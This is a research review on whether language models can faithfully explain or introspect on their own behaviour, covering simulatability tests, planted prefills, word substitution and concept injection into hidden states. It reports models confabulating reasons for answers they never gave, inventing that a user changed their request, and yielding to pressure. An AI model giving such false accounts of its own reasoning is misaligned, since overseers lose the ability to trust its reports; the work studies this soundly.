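Researchers usually haven't planted the reasons for a model's answer, so they have no known reasons to compare its explanation with. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and gives his age as a reason, an observer has more reason to expect a different diagnosis for a similar but younger patient.

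The observer, which is another language model, sees a question, the first model's answer and a second, similar question. It predicts the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

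Suppose an observer makes 1,000 predictions and gets 700 right without explanations and 790 right with them. Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 90 extra correct predictions are a net figure, so the explanations could, for example, have fixed 120 mistakes and caused 30 new ones.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from real data tables on subjects such as patients, employees and bank customers. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol level. Five models served as observers, and the average gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model's explanations they read.

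Although explanations helped on average, between about 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, misled every observer into a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least useful for these dilemmas, with a gain of 6%, and most useful for diagnosing diabetes, with a gain of 43%.

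Inconsistent answers also limit the gain. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a gain of 78%. The model's explanations provided a gain of 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

A gain doesn't show that the model has privileged access, because any sensible explanation might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each family:

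| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The differences are consistent but small. Explanations from another model family provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations, a difference of 3 points means about nine more correct predictions per 1,000.

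Reasoning models could get this advantage by summarizing the long reasoning traces they write before responding, which the outsider never saw. Anyone who read the traces might be able to summarize them equally well, so the advantage would come from extra information rather than privileged access. The Gemma 3 models don't produce reasoning traces and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

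The result for Gemma isn't conclusive. The researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation given first could influence the answer much as a short reasoning trace would. Comparing the advantage in the two orders would show how much this matters. For the reasoning models, researchers could give the trace to an outsider and ask it to write the explanation.

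The outside models in this experiment were also a fairly weak comparison. They explained their own answers, and were not asked to explain the other model's or shown how it had answered other questions. Since they all came from other model families, similarity could also account for the advantage, and an explanation from a closely related model might have been just as useful.

Explanations of more unusual behavior may not help observers. *Would this change your answer?* collected unexpected responses to mostly real user prompts and asked the models for their reasons. Untrained models' explanations did not help observers. After training on good explanations, the models wrote confident, specific accounts that helped weak observers but misled strong ones. A model that classifies a patient from about eight listed features can give only a limited number of reasons, so a plausible one has a good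 chance of being right, whereas an odd mistake in a long conversation can have many more causes.

### Would the answer have been different?

Researchers can avoid scoring open-ended explanations by asking the model how a specific change to the prompt would affect its answer. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 descriptions of 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and another left them out to show each model's actual decision without that information.

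The researchers measured answers by the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". Qwen's ordinary answers differed from its blind answers by 1.34 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. When they told it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, the average difference grew to 5.46, enough to turn 50% into 99.6%. For GPT-4.1, the difference rose from 3.85 to 9.24.

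The models' attempts to simulate ignorance were therefore further from the truth than their ordinary answers. The experiment had no outside observer, but an outsider who had seen a model's ordinary answer could have made a better estimate than the model by repeating that answer.

Training helps a lot with simpler changes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "The answer is B", with the letter picked at random. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to say whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the answer would then be. Each model trained on about 12,600 examples of its own behavior and, separately, on examples of the other's. The table shows how often both parts of the prediction were right:

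| Whose answers? | Qwen predicting | Llama predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama's | 56.7% | 63.8% |

Without training, both models were right less than 10% of the time. After training, Qwen had a self-advantage of 25 percentage points and Llama had a self-advantage of 7. Averaging the two cancels out differences in general skill and gives a self-advantage of 16 points.

### Knowing the answer or knowing the reason

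A model can do well on the hint task without any information about how hints affect it. Suppose it always follows hints, and the hint is B. If it would have answered C without the hint, removing the hint changes its answer to C, and if it would have answered B, its answer stays the same. The model only has to answer the question while ignoring the hint, which is the kind of self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed.

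Qwen was close to this situation. Removing the hint changed its answer on 67% of the training questions. A hint chosen at random from four options differs from a model's own answer about 75% of the time, so Qwen must have followed roughly nine out of ten of those hints. Li and colleagues gave Llama a weaker hint, that the answer to a previous, unrelated question was B. Llama's answer depended on the hint only 37% of the time. It followed about half of the hints that differed from its own answer, so to predict its answers, it had to distinguish the hints it would follow from those it wouldn't.

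When predicting whether an answer would change, Qwen scored 87.0 on its own answers, while Llama scored 70.5 on Qwen's. (The score weights changed and unchanged answers equally, with a maximum of 100.) On Llama's answers, Llama scored 74.2 and Qwen 71.3. The self-advantage was large for Qwen, which mostly needed to predict its own unhinted answer, and small for Llama, which also needed to predict whether a hint would change its answer. Two models are too few to prove that this difference explains the gap, and Llama was a weaker predictor in general.

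Similarity between models may also contribute, because Qwen and Llama are unrelated. In another task, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe which texts activate particular patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. For these patterns, at least, close relatives did as well as the model itself. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and its instruction-tuned version scored 77.1, while Qwen scored 70.3.

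Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, compared a model with a closely related one on the hint task. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier behavior, with a penalty for changing how it answered ordinary questions, but its answers still changed somewhat. The outsider was a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B, trained on the first model's new answers and explanations. The first model explained its own behavior correctly about 88% of the time, and the outsider explained the first model's behavior correctly 78.5% of the time.

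This advantage is harder to attribute to general similarity, since the two models started from the same parameters. Other results suggest how the advantage arises. The first model's explanations matched its new behavior better than the old behavior it had learned to explain. When the two behaviors required different explanations, the model gave the one that fit its new behavior 79% of the time. The researchers also trained a copy of Qwen to explain Llama's behavior, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of questions. This copy's explanations still fit its own behavior better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell to 69%.

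The training therefore seems to have taught the model a procedure, such as working out its answer without the hint and reporting it, rather than a set of facts. The outsider probably learned the same procedure, but applying it gave the outsider's own answer instead of the first model's. Guo and colleagues also found that replacing hidden states in ways that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too (r = .89), which fits the idea that the model uses much of the same computation to answer and to explain. Without the penalty for changing its answers, the correlation was .53, and the model's explanations fit its old behavior better than its new behavior.

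### Edits to real prompts

*Would this change your answer?* tests predictions about how prompt edits affect behavior that nobody planted in the model. In its pipeline, CHIVE, an investigator (usually Claude Opus 4.6) reads a model's responses, picks out something unexpected and tries 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

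Each edit yields a claim that the edit would make the behavior much more or less common. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Even the false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

The study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on about 24,000 claims about its own behavior, and also trained each on the same number of claims about the other. On new claims about either model, the one trained on the other's behavior did as well as the one trained on its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation and had no training on either model's behavior, was about as accurate as the trained models or slightly better.

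Giving the outsider information about hidden states didn't improve its predictions. Opus 4.8 could use three kinds of tool on the target model: one that answers questions about hidden states, one that describes them in words and one that breaks them down into labeled features. For claims about Gemma-3-27B, Opus 4.8's AUROC was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit from the tools either.

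The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. The descriptions produced by one tool included such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims. The hidden states might still contain this information in a form that the tools miss, so this result isn't evidence that the model lacks it.

### Why do the results differ?

Li and colleagues found a large self-advantage, and *Would this change your answer?* found none, although both compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The models are therefore unlikely to be the reason, but the tasks differ in several ways:

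| | Li and colleagues | *Would this change your answer?* |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the prompt | Removing one kind of hint | Thousands of different edits |
| What the outsider sees | The question and the hint | The whole conversation, including the target's response, and how often it behaves this way |
| What it predicts | Whether the answer changes, and the new letter | Whether a behavior becomes much more or less common |
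| Training examples per target | About 12,600 | About 24,000 |

The second row may be the most important. In the hint task, the outsider never saw the target's answer, so it had to guess both that answer and the hint's effect. The target could work out its own answer as it read the question. In the CHIVE test, everyone saw the response, so the target didn't have this advantage.

The behavior to predict was also more complicated than in the hint task, where the answer is a single letter. Whether a model will misdescribe a function depends on a long response. Binder's models, too, had an advantage only for short answers.

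*Would this change your answer?* offers two other explanations. Self-advantages may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none in a hint task with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Alternatively, models may have to learn how the target generally behaves before they can use private information, and this takes more examples when the behavior is so varied. In that case, an advantage might appear with more training.

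Researchers could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time. They could show the outsider the target's answers in the hint task, restrict the CHIVE edits to prompts with one-word answers, or train on many more claims. If the self-advantage in the hint task disappeared once the outsider saw the answers, it would have come from knowing the answer rather than the reason.

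## Do models defend answers they did not give?

A model can often justify an answer by rereading it and thinking of a good reason for it, which an outsider could do just as well. To test whether its explanations depend on anything more, researchers can ask it to explain an answer it did not give as if it were its own. The idea comes from choice blindness experiments, in which people explained why they had picked a face they had actually rejected.

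### Telling a model it chose the other option

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave fifteen models 200 pairs of chatbot responses. Each model chose one response from each pair as better and explained why. The experimenter then told the model it had chosen the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 usually objected, but once it reversed both its choice and its reasons, praising Response A as "focused, clear, and relevant" after having called it "unhelpful and repetitive".

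Wu also tested 50 people, who missed 91% of 200 swaps. But they saw the wrong response on a page that said they had selected it, with no record of their real choice. The models' real choices were still in the conversation, which a model draws on in full for each token it produces. Anyone else with the transcript could have caught the error, so the models' low acceptance rates are not evidence of self-knowledge.

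When models gave only a letter in the first step, with no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and one became less likely. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the claim against their earlier text. However, the models could still read the letter they had given, so some may have gone along with the experimenter. When the experimenter named the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time.

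### Planting an answer in the transcript

A closer equivalent of the card trick is to change the record of what the model said. Some companies let developers do this by "prefilling", which means writing the beginning of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and having the model continue as if it had written the text.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice planted answers to harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model made the same choice every time, which left 652 of 1,527 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. They then planted text favoring the rejected option in the model's reply, let the model continue, and asked it whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier text.

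Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm about its own text, but it missed most of the planted text:

| Where the planted text appeared | Noticed | Noticed when the text imitated the model's usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| In its reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| At the start of its answer | 35% | 0% |
| As a complete earlier answer | 9% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 had written the planted text itself, at the researchers' request. For the last column, it also had five of its normal replies to imitate.

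Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have detected planted text mostly by its style. It did much better when it could reason before its verdict, but it usually cited an unusual format or phrasing that didn't sound like its own, which an outsider familiar with its replies could also notice. When it had to answer immediately, it almost never noticed that the text imitating its style contradicted its preferences.

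Another experiment by Wang and colleagues works as a test of outside observers, because the models judged conversations they had not written. The researchers took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one of the assistant's messages in each with text from another source, and asked 14 models how likely it was that the message had a different author from the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.75. Opus 4.5's yes-or-no verdicts on its own conversations are equivalent to AUROCs between about 0.55 and 0.68. The results show that a model can spot many swaps without knowing anything about the author's internal states. They don't prove that outsiders do better, because the two tests used different texts and rating scales.

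(Some clues have nothing to do with the author. Software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages in one set of transcripts, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a reason to disown the messages.)

Models also make up reasons for planted answers that they go on to reject. Opus 4.5 prefers a wildflower garden to a lawn. When the researchers planted an earlier answer favoring the lawn, it switched back to the garden and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued," although it had never given that answer. In another case, the planted answer condemned waking a niece for school. The model took this back and blamed "overthinking".

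On questions about ethics and AI safety, Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted position in 87% of trials with planted reasoning, compared with 49% for everyday preferences. But its ability to identify planted text fell almost to chance. So a model can reject an answer because it disagrees with it, without showing any sign that it knows the answer wasn't its own.

Models also have trouble detecting edits to their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), their accuracy was usually modestly above chance, and the difference was typically not significant.

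### Changing words as the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered answers while 19 open models were writing them. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with a word such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model continued from there. Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, depending on the model. Fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted.

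The models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" A smaller Qwen model suggested that the user had made a typo. These explanations are false, but they are reasonable guesses, since nobody had told the models that someone might change their words.

After a substitution, the next words became less predictable to every model. Cetoli takes this as a sign that the models register the interference internally even when they don't mention it. But the next words would probably also become less predictable to a model reading somebody else's garbled sentence, so this isn't evidence that the models were monitoring themselves.

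### How models differ from people holding the wrong photograph

In the photograph study, the card trick didn't change anyone's memory of the faces. But a language model normally has no memory of a conversation separate from the text. It computes its hidden states from the text, so changing the text also changes its memory.

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "tea" or "coffee". It draws "tea", and a researcher changes the word to "coffee" before the conversation continues. Every later hidden state will be the same as if the model had drawn "coffee" itself, so it can't detect the swap. At most, a model can detect that it was unlikely to give a particular answer.

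Training may also encourage models to accept planted answers. Models learn to predict how a text continues, and someone who has stated an opinion usually goes on to defend it. A model that defends a planted answer may be producing the likely continuation of the transcript rather than misremembering its choice.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer. This tendency was much weaker when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

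### Injecting an intention

Since the text alone can't show whether a model remembers what it meant to say, Lindsey changed the model's hidden states and left the text as it was. The experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has four steps:

1. Show the model a sentence and ask for the word that comes to mind.
2. Fill in its reply with a random word that doesn't fit, such as "bread".
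3. Ask, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically call it an accident.
4. Run the conversation again, but add a vector for "bread" to the hidden states while the model processes the sentence, before the planted reply.

With the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident. Sometimes it said it had meant the word and invented a reason for thinking of bread. In one case, it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and withdrew the claim.

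The first three steps don't require access to internal states, because anyone reading the transcript can see that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. The injection makes the experiment informative because the transcript up to the model's verdict is the same with and without it. Someone who reads only the text therefore has no basis for giving different verdicts. If the model's verdict changes, it must depend on something in the hidden states.

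Lindsey repeated this with 50 sentence-word pairs and several controls. He injected a different word to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting the right word only during the follow-up question, after the planted reply, did not reduce the disavowals in the same way. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, and larger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in older Claude models.

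It is less clear what information in the hidden states the model uses. It may recall a prediction it made before the reply, or it may work out again what it would have said, using a representation of the sentence that now includes the injected concept "bread". Lindsey describes these as two ends of a spectrum, and the injection could affect the verdict in either case.

The experiment also does not show a self-advantage. The injection made the model claim a word that the experimenter had written, whereas an outsider would still have called the word an accident and been right about who wrote it. The model might be right in another sense if it would have said "bread" on its own under the injection. Researchers could check this by injecting the same vector into the same layer and letting the model answer freely.

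Models don't always rely on such a mechanism to disown a reply, either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question about planted harmful replies. The models claimed 25% of the replies as intended, and their disavowals depended largely on safety training and the wording of the question.

### Injecting a request

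In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) used injections to change what six reasoning models believed the user had asked for. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four were versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other two were QwQ-32B and Nemotron-7B.

Ou recorded a model's hidden states as it prepared to write a haiku about one topic, such as a quark, and removed a component that wasn't specific to the topic. He then added the rest to the hidden states at the end of a prompt that asked for a haiku about a cellphone. When the model had to quote the request it had received, it named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

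The haikus followed the injection too, even when the prompt included a warning. These are the results for the four models whose haikus could be scored, with 96 haikus in each row:

| Warning in the prompt | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| "Something is off" | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% |
| Names the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% |

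Some models explained the conflict by falsely claiming that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. In one case, the user had asked for a haiku about a quark, and the injected topic was an antibiotic. The model wrote in its reasoning that the user had first asked about a quark but "then corrected themselves and said antibiotics".

Ou counted such stories in 72 reasoning traces from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They appeared in 8% of traces after the vague warning, 33% after the instruction to reread and 46% after the warning that named the true topic. In the other traces, the model kept to the injected topic without a story. These rates are approximate because a person who independently labeled 24 of the traces disagreed with the original labels on three.

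Several controls make it unlikely that the injection merely disrupted the models:

- Injecting a different concept left the probability of the original concept's words at 0.05 during the answer, compared with 0.84 when the concepts matched.
- A more standard way of steering a model with a concept vector never produced a coherent haiku on the injected topic. When it was strong enough to change the topic, the text broke down into repetition.
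- When the prompt openly asked for the other topic and the warning named the original one, the model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases. The injection was therefore harder to correct than a written request.

Even so, the model may be misperceiving its request rather than defending a belief about it. If its hidden states represent the request as being about antibiotics, then quoting "antibiotics" is an honest report of what it read. Ou replies by pointing to a test in which the injection came after both the request and the warning, so it didn't affect the words that named the true topic. The Qwen model still misquoted its request in 7 of 8 cases.

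This shows that the injection can override text the model has already processed, but the model may still be drawing a sensible conclusion from bad information. If its hidden states contain two conflicting requests, an obvious explanation is that the user changed their mind. That explanation is false, but a careful reader given both requests in writing might reach it too.

An outsider would report the request far more accurately than these models, because it is written in the prompt. Assuming a reader can always copy it correctly, the self-advantage is about 0.02 − 1, or −0.98. Outsiders had more trouble identifying the cause of the failures. Ou showed some of the failures to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking without revealing the injections, and at first they blamed poor training or software bugs. When Ou paired the topics at random, Claude considered interference with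 the hidden states a strong possibility.

### Designing a fairer swap

A better test would use answers that look plausible for the model but that it would rarely give. Suppose model A always prefers indie games. Researchers could plant an answer favoring blockbusters, written in A's usual style, in half of the conversations and leave A's real answer in the rest. A reader who doesn't know A's taste would then have little basis for telling the planted answers from the real ones. The imitation condition in Wang's experiment is close to this test, and Opus 4.5 did poorly in it.

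Outside models should get the same transcripts and the same question about which answers are A's own. They should also see examples of A's writing and some of its other choices, since A could have learned about its habits during training. One of these models should be a copy of A that is given the transcript as someone else's conversation. If the copy does equally well, A's preferences among the games were enough to identify its answers. To test whether A also remembers an intention, researchers would have to keep the text the same and change the hidden states, as Lindsey did.

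Researchers should also ask model A to explain both its real answers and the planted ones, and have judges compare the explanations without knowing which are which. In a similar study with people, Wu found that some of the reasons they gave for a response they had not chosen fit the one they had chosen. If the judges can tell model A's explanations apart, that may only mean that some answers, such as indie games, are easier to defend. An outside model should therefore argue for the same answers, to show how much of the difference comes from the answers themselves.

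## Can models report what is happening inside their own networks?

A model could correctly report something about its hidden states without privileged access. It computes those states from the text, so someone who reads the same text can often guess something about them without seeing them. For example, a sentence about cruelty tends to produce different hidden states from a sentence about kindness, and anyone can tell the two sentences apart.

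Researchers have used two main designs. In one, they calculate a label from the model's hidden states and ask the model to predict it. In the other, they change the hidden states and ask the model whether it notices anything.

### Labels made from hidden states

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of the first design, which Singh and colleagues describe and re-examine. It uses short first-person statements, some of which describe something unethical. "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is fine, for instance, but the same sentence with "hated" is not. The procedure has four steps:

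1. Run the model on several hundred statements and train a probe to tell from the hidden states which ones describe something unethical.
2. The probe defines a direction $w$ in the space of hidden states. For each new statement, with hidden state $h$, calculate the score $s = w \cdot h$, which measures how far the state lies in that direction.
3. Split the scores into a high group and a low group, and label the statements 1 or 0 accordingly.
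4. In a new conversation, show the model some statements with their labels and ask it to label another one.

The models did considerably better than chance. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could monitor their own hidden states. In a second version, the direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

But the model can do the last step without consulting its hidden states. It can infer from the examples, as any reader could, that most statements with one label describe bad behavior, and then classify the next statement by its content.

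Singh and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so it learned an arbitrary direction unrelated to ethics. The probe's labels still depended on the model's hidden states, so a model that could read those states could in principle learn to predict the labels. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

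For the second version, they trained an outside classifier on input embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before it processes any context. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. An outsider could therefore have matched the model by knowing only which words were in each statement.

The shuffling test is hard to pass. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, and the model saw fewer than 500 examples, so many directions would have fitted the examples equally well. Even an observer with perfect access to the hidden states might have picked the wrong one. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, and accuracy was low again. However, an arbitrary direction may also be irrelevant to anything the model does. Similarly, people can't report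 the activity of a random group of their neurons, even though they can usually tell when they are hungry.

### Memory against the prompt

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) asked models about something more meaningful, the conflict between a fact they had learned and a false claim in the prompt. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt says it is Rome. To measure how strongly the hidden states represented each answer, the researchers copied a hidden state into a second prompt, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I will tell you about x", and checked whether the continuation mentioned Paris. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the share of continuations that mentioned it, across all layers and steps of the original answer.

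They divided the values into three groups, showed the model 30 examples and asked it which group a new case belonged to. Singh and colleagues then trained probes on nothing but the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes had no information about the rest of the prompt, including whether it contained a false claim. These are the accuracies:

| Belief dominance to predict | The model itself | Probe with two names |
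|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, answer in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The probes' results show that a model could get these scores without examining its own internal states. Their lead doesn't show that the models had less information, because the probes trained on 450 examples and the models were given only 30. Models tend to recall common facts more reliably, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how often the people and places appear in training text, which anyone with a large collection of text could count.

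### The same sentence fifty times

A better test would use a quantity that nobody can work out from the conversation, as Aoki and colleagues require for strict privileged access. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their own brain activity. In one form, a person tries to make a circle on a screen grow. A computer sets the circle's size from a measurement of her brain activity, but nobody tells her how the two are related.

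In a similar earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model labeled sentences and told it to write a new one that imitated label 1. The model's hidden states shifted in the intended direction. Aoki and colleagues point out that the model could produce this shift by writing an obviously kind sentence.

In the new design, the model had to write the same sentence on every turn of a 50-turn session. After each turn, a probe calculated a score between 0 and 100 from the model's hidden states. The model was shown the score, and its task was to raise it. The probe might measure how positive the sentence seemed. In some sessions positive states earned high scores, in others negative states did, and in a third group the scores were random. Someone reading the conversation would see a repeated sentence and a list of numbers, with no explanation of what the numbers measured.

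The researchers ran 120 comparisons, covering four models, three kinds of probe, five layers and two outcomes (the probe's output and the model's own verdict on the sentence). In 45 of them, far more than chance would produce, the sessions with opposite rewards differed significantly in the right direction, but all the effects were small. Significant differences appeared in 24 of 40 comparisons for sentiment but only 8 of 40 for whether a statement was true. Qwen3-8B had 19 significant results out of 30, and the larger Qwen3-32B had 6.

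Even these results may overstate the models' control, because the scores are part of the text the model reads. If the probe already rates a sentence as fairly positive, sessions that reward positivity will show high scores and sessions that reward negativity will show low ones. High scores may then work like praise and make the conversation more positive, so the hidden states could differ as predicted even if the model had no control over them. This would also explain why sentiment had the most significant results. Researchers could test for this effect by giving the model scores recorded in a different session, so that its own hidden states no longer affected the scores.

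The weak results don't prove that models lack control, either. The probes were only 73% accurate on average, so a model that tried to follow their scores had an imperfect guide.

### Reporting the value of a neuron

Models may do badly at these tasks because they were never trained to read their hidden states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report internal quantities such as the activation of one neuron at a given token. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the real values on new text.

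The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one. If the report depended on the neuron, it should have followed the new value, but it didn't do so in the later layers for tokens before the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that normally accompany it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. The estimates were good, but another network might learn to make similar ones from the text.

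Adding replaced values to the training fixed most of the problem, and the reports then tracked the neuron's value whether it was natural or artificial. But the skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers that weren't in the training. At least for neurons, the reports were numbers from an extra component that the researchers had attached to the model's last layer, rather than statements in words. In this respect, the trained model resembles a model with a built-in probe.

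### Detecting an injected concept

The second main design applies the same idea to states that have a meaning. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words, such as "dust". He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words in the same prompt:

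$$v_{\text{dust}} = h_{\text{dust}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}$$

The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information. To inject the concept, he added the vector to the model's hidden states in one layer while it processed a different prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{dust}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and was asked whether it detected one. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

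Another model judged the replies, counting a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect an injected thought.

If half of the trials contain an injection, a model with these rates gives the right verdict on 60% of them. A person who read only the prompt would be right 50% of the time, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. The self-advantage is therefore about 10 percentage points. It could be larger, because noticing the injection but naming the wrong concept counted as a failure. But this estimate uses the best of many settings, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

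An outsider who also reads the model's reply can sometimes identify an injected word better than the model can. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A reader who knew about the experiment would suspect an injection and know which word it was.

Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The vectors might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, but they didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. They might also make the model more likely to mention dust, and claiming to have detected dust would be one way to mention it. To test this, he told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust without claiming to have detected it. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

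Random vectors, which don't stand for any concept, were harder to detect. Even with a much stronger injection, Opus 4.1 detected them in only 9 of 100 trials, and it reported that they were about things like mirrors or Pennsylvania. This suggests that a model can detect an injection without correctly identifying what it contains.

### "Apple"

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested that possibility with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in control trials without one. But there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so Qwen's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

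The models were much worse at naming the concept. Correct identifications peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. Three more experiments support this:

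- They changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to the concept word, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's correct identifications by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detections by no more than 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They measured how far into a reply Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct answers came after about 15 words when the injection was in an early layer and 43 when it was in a later one.

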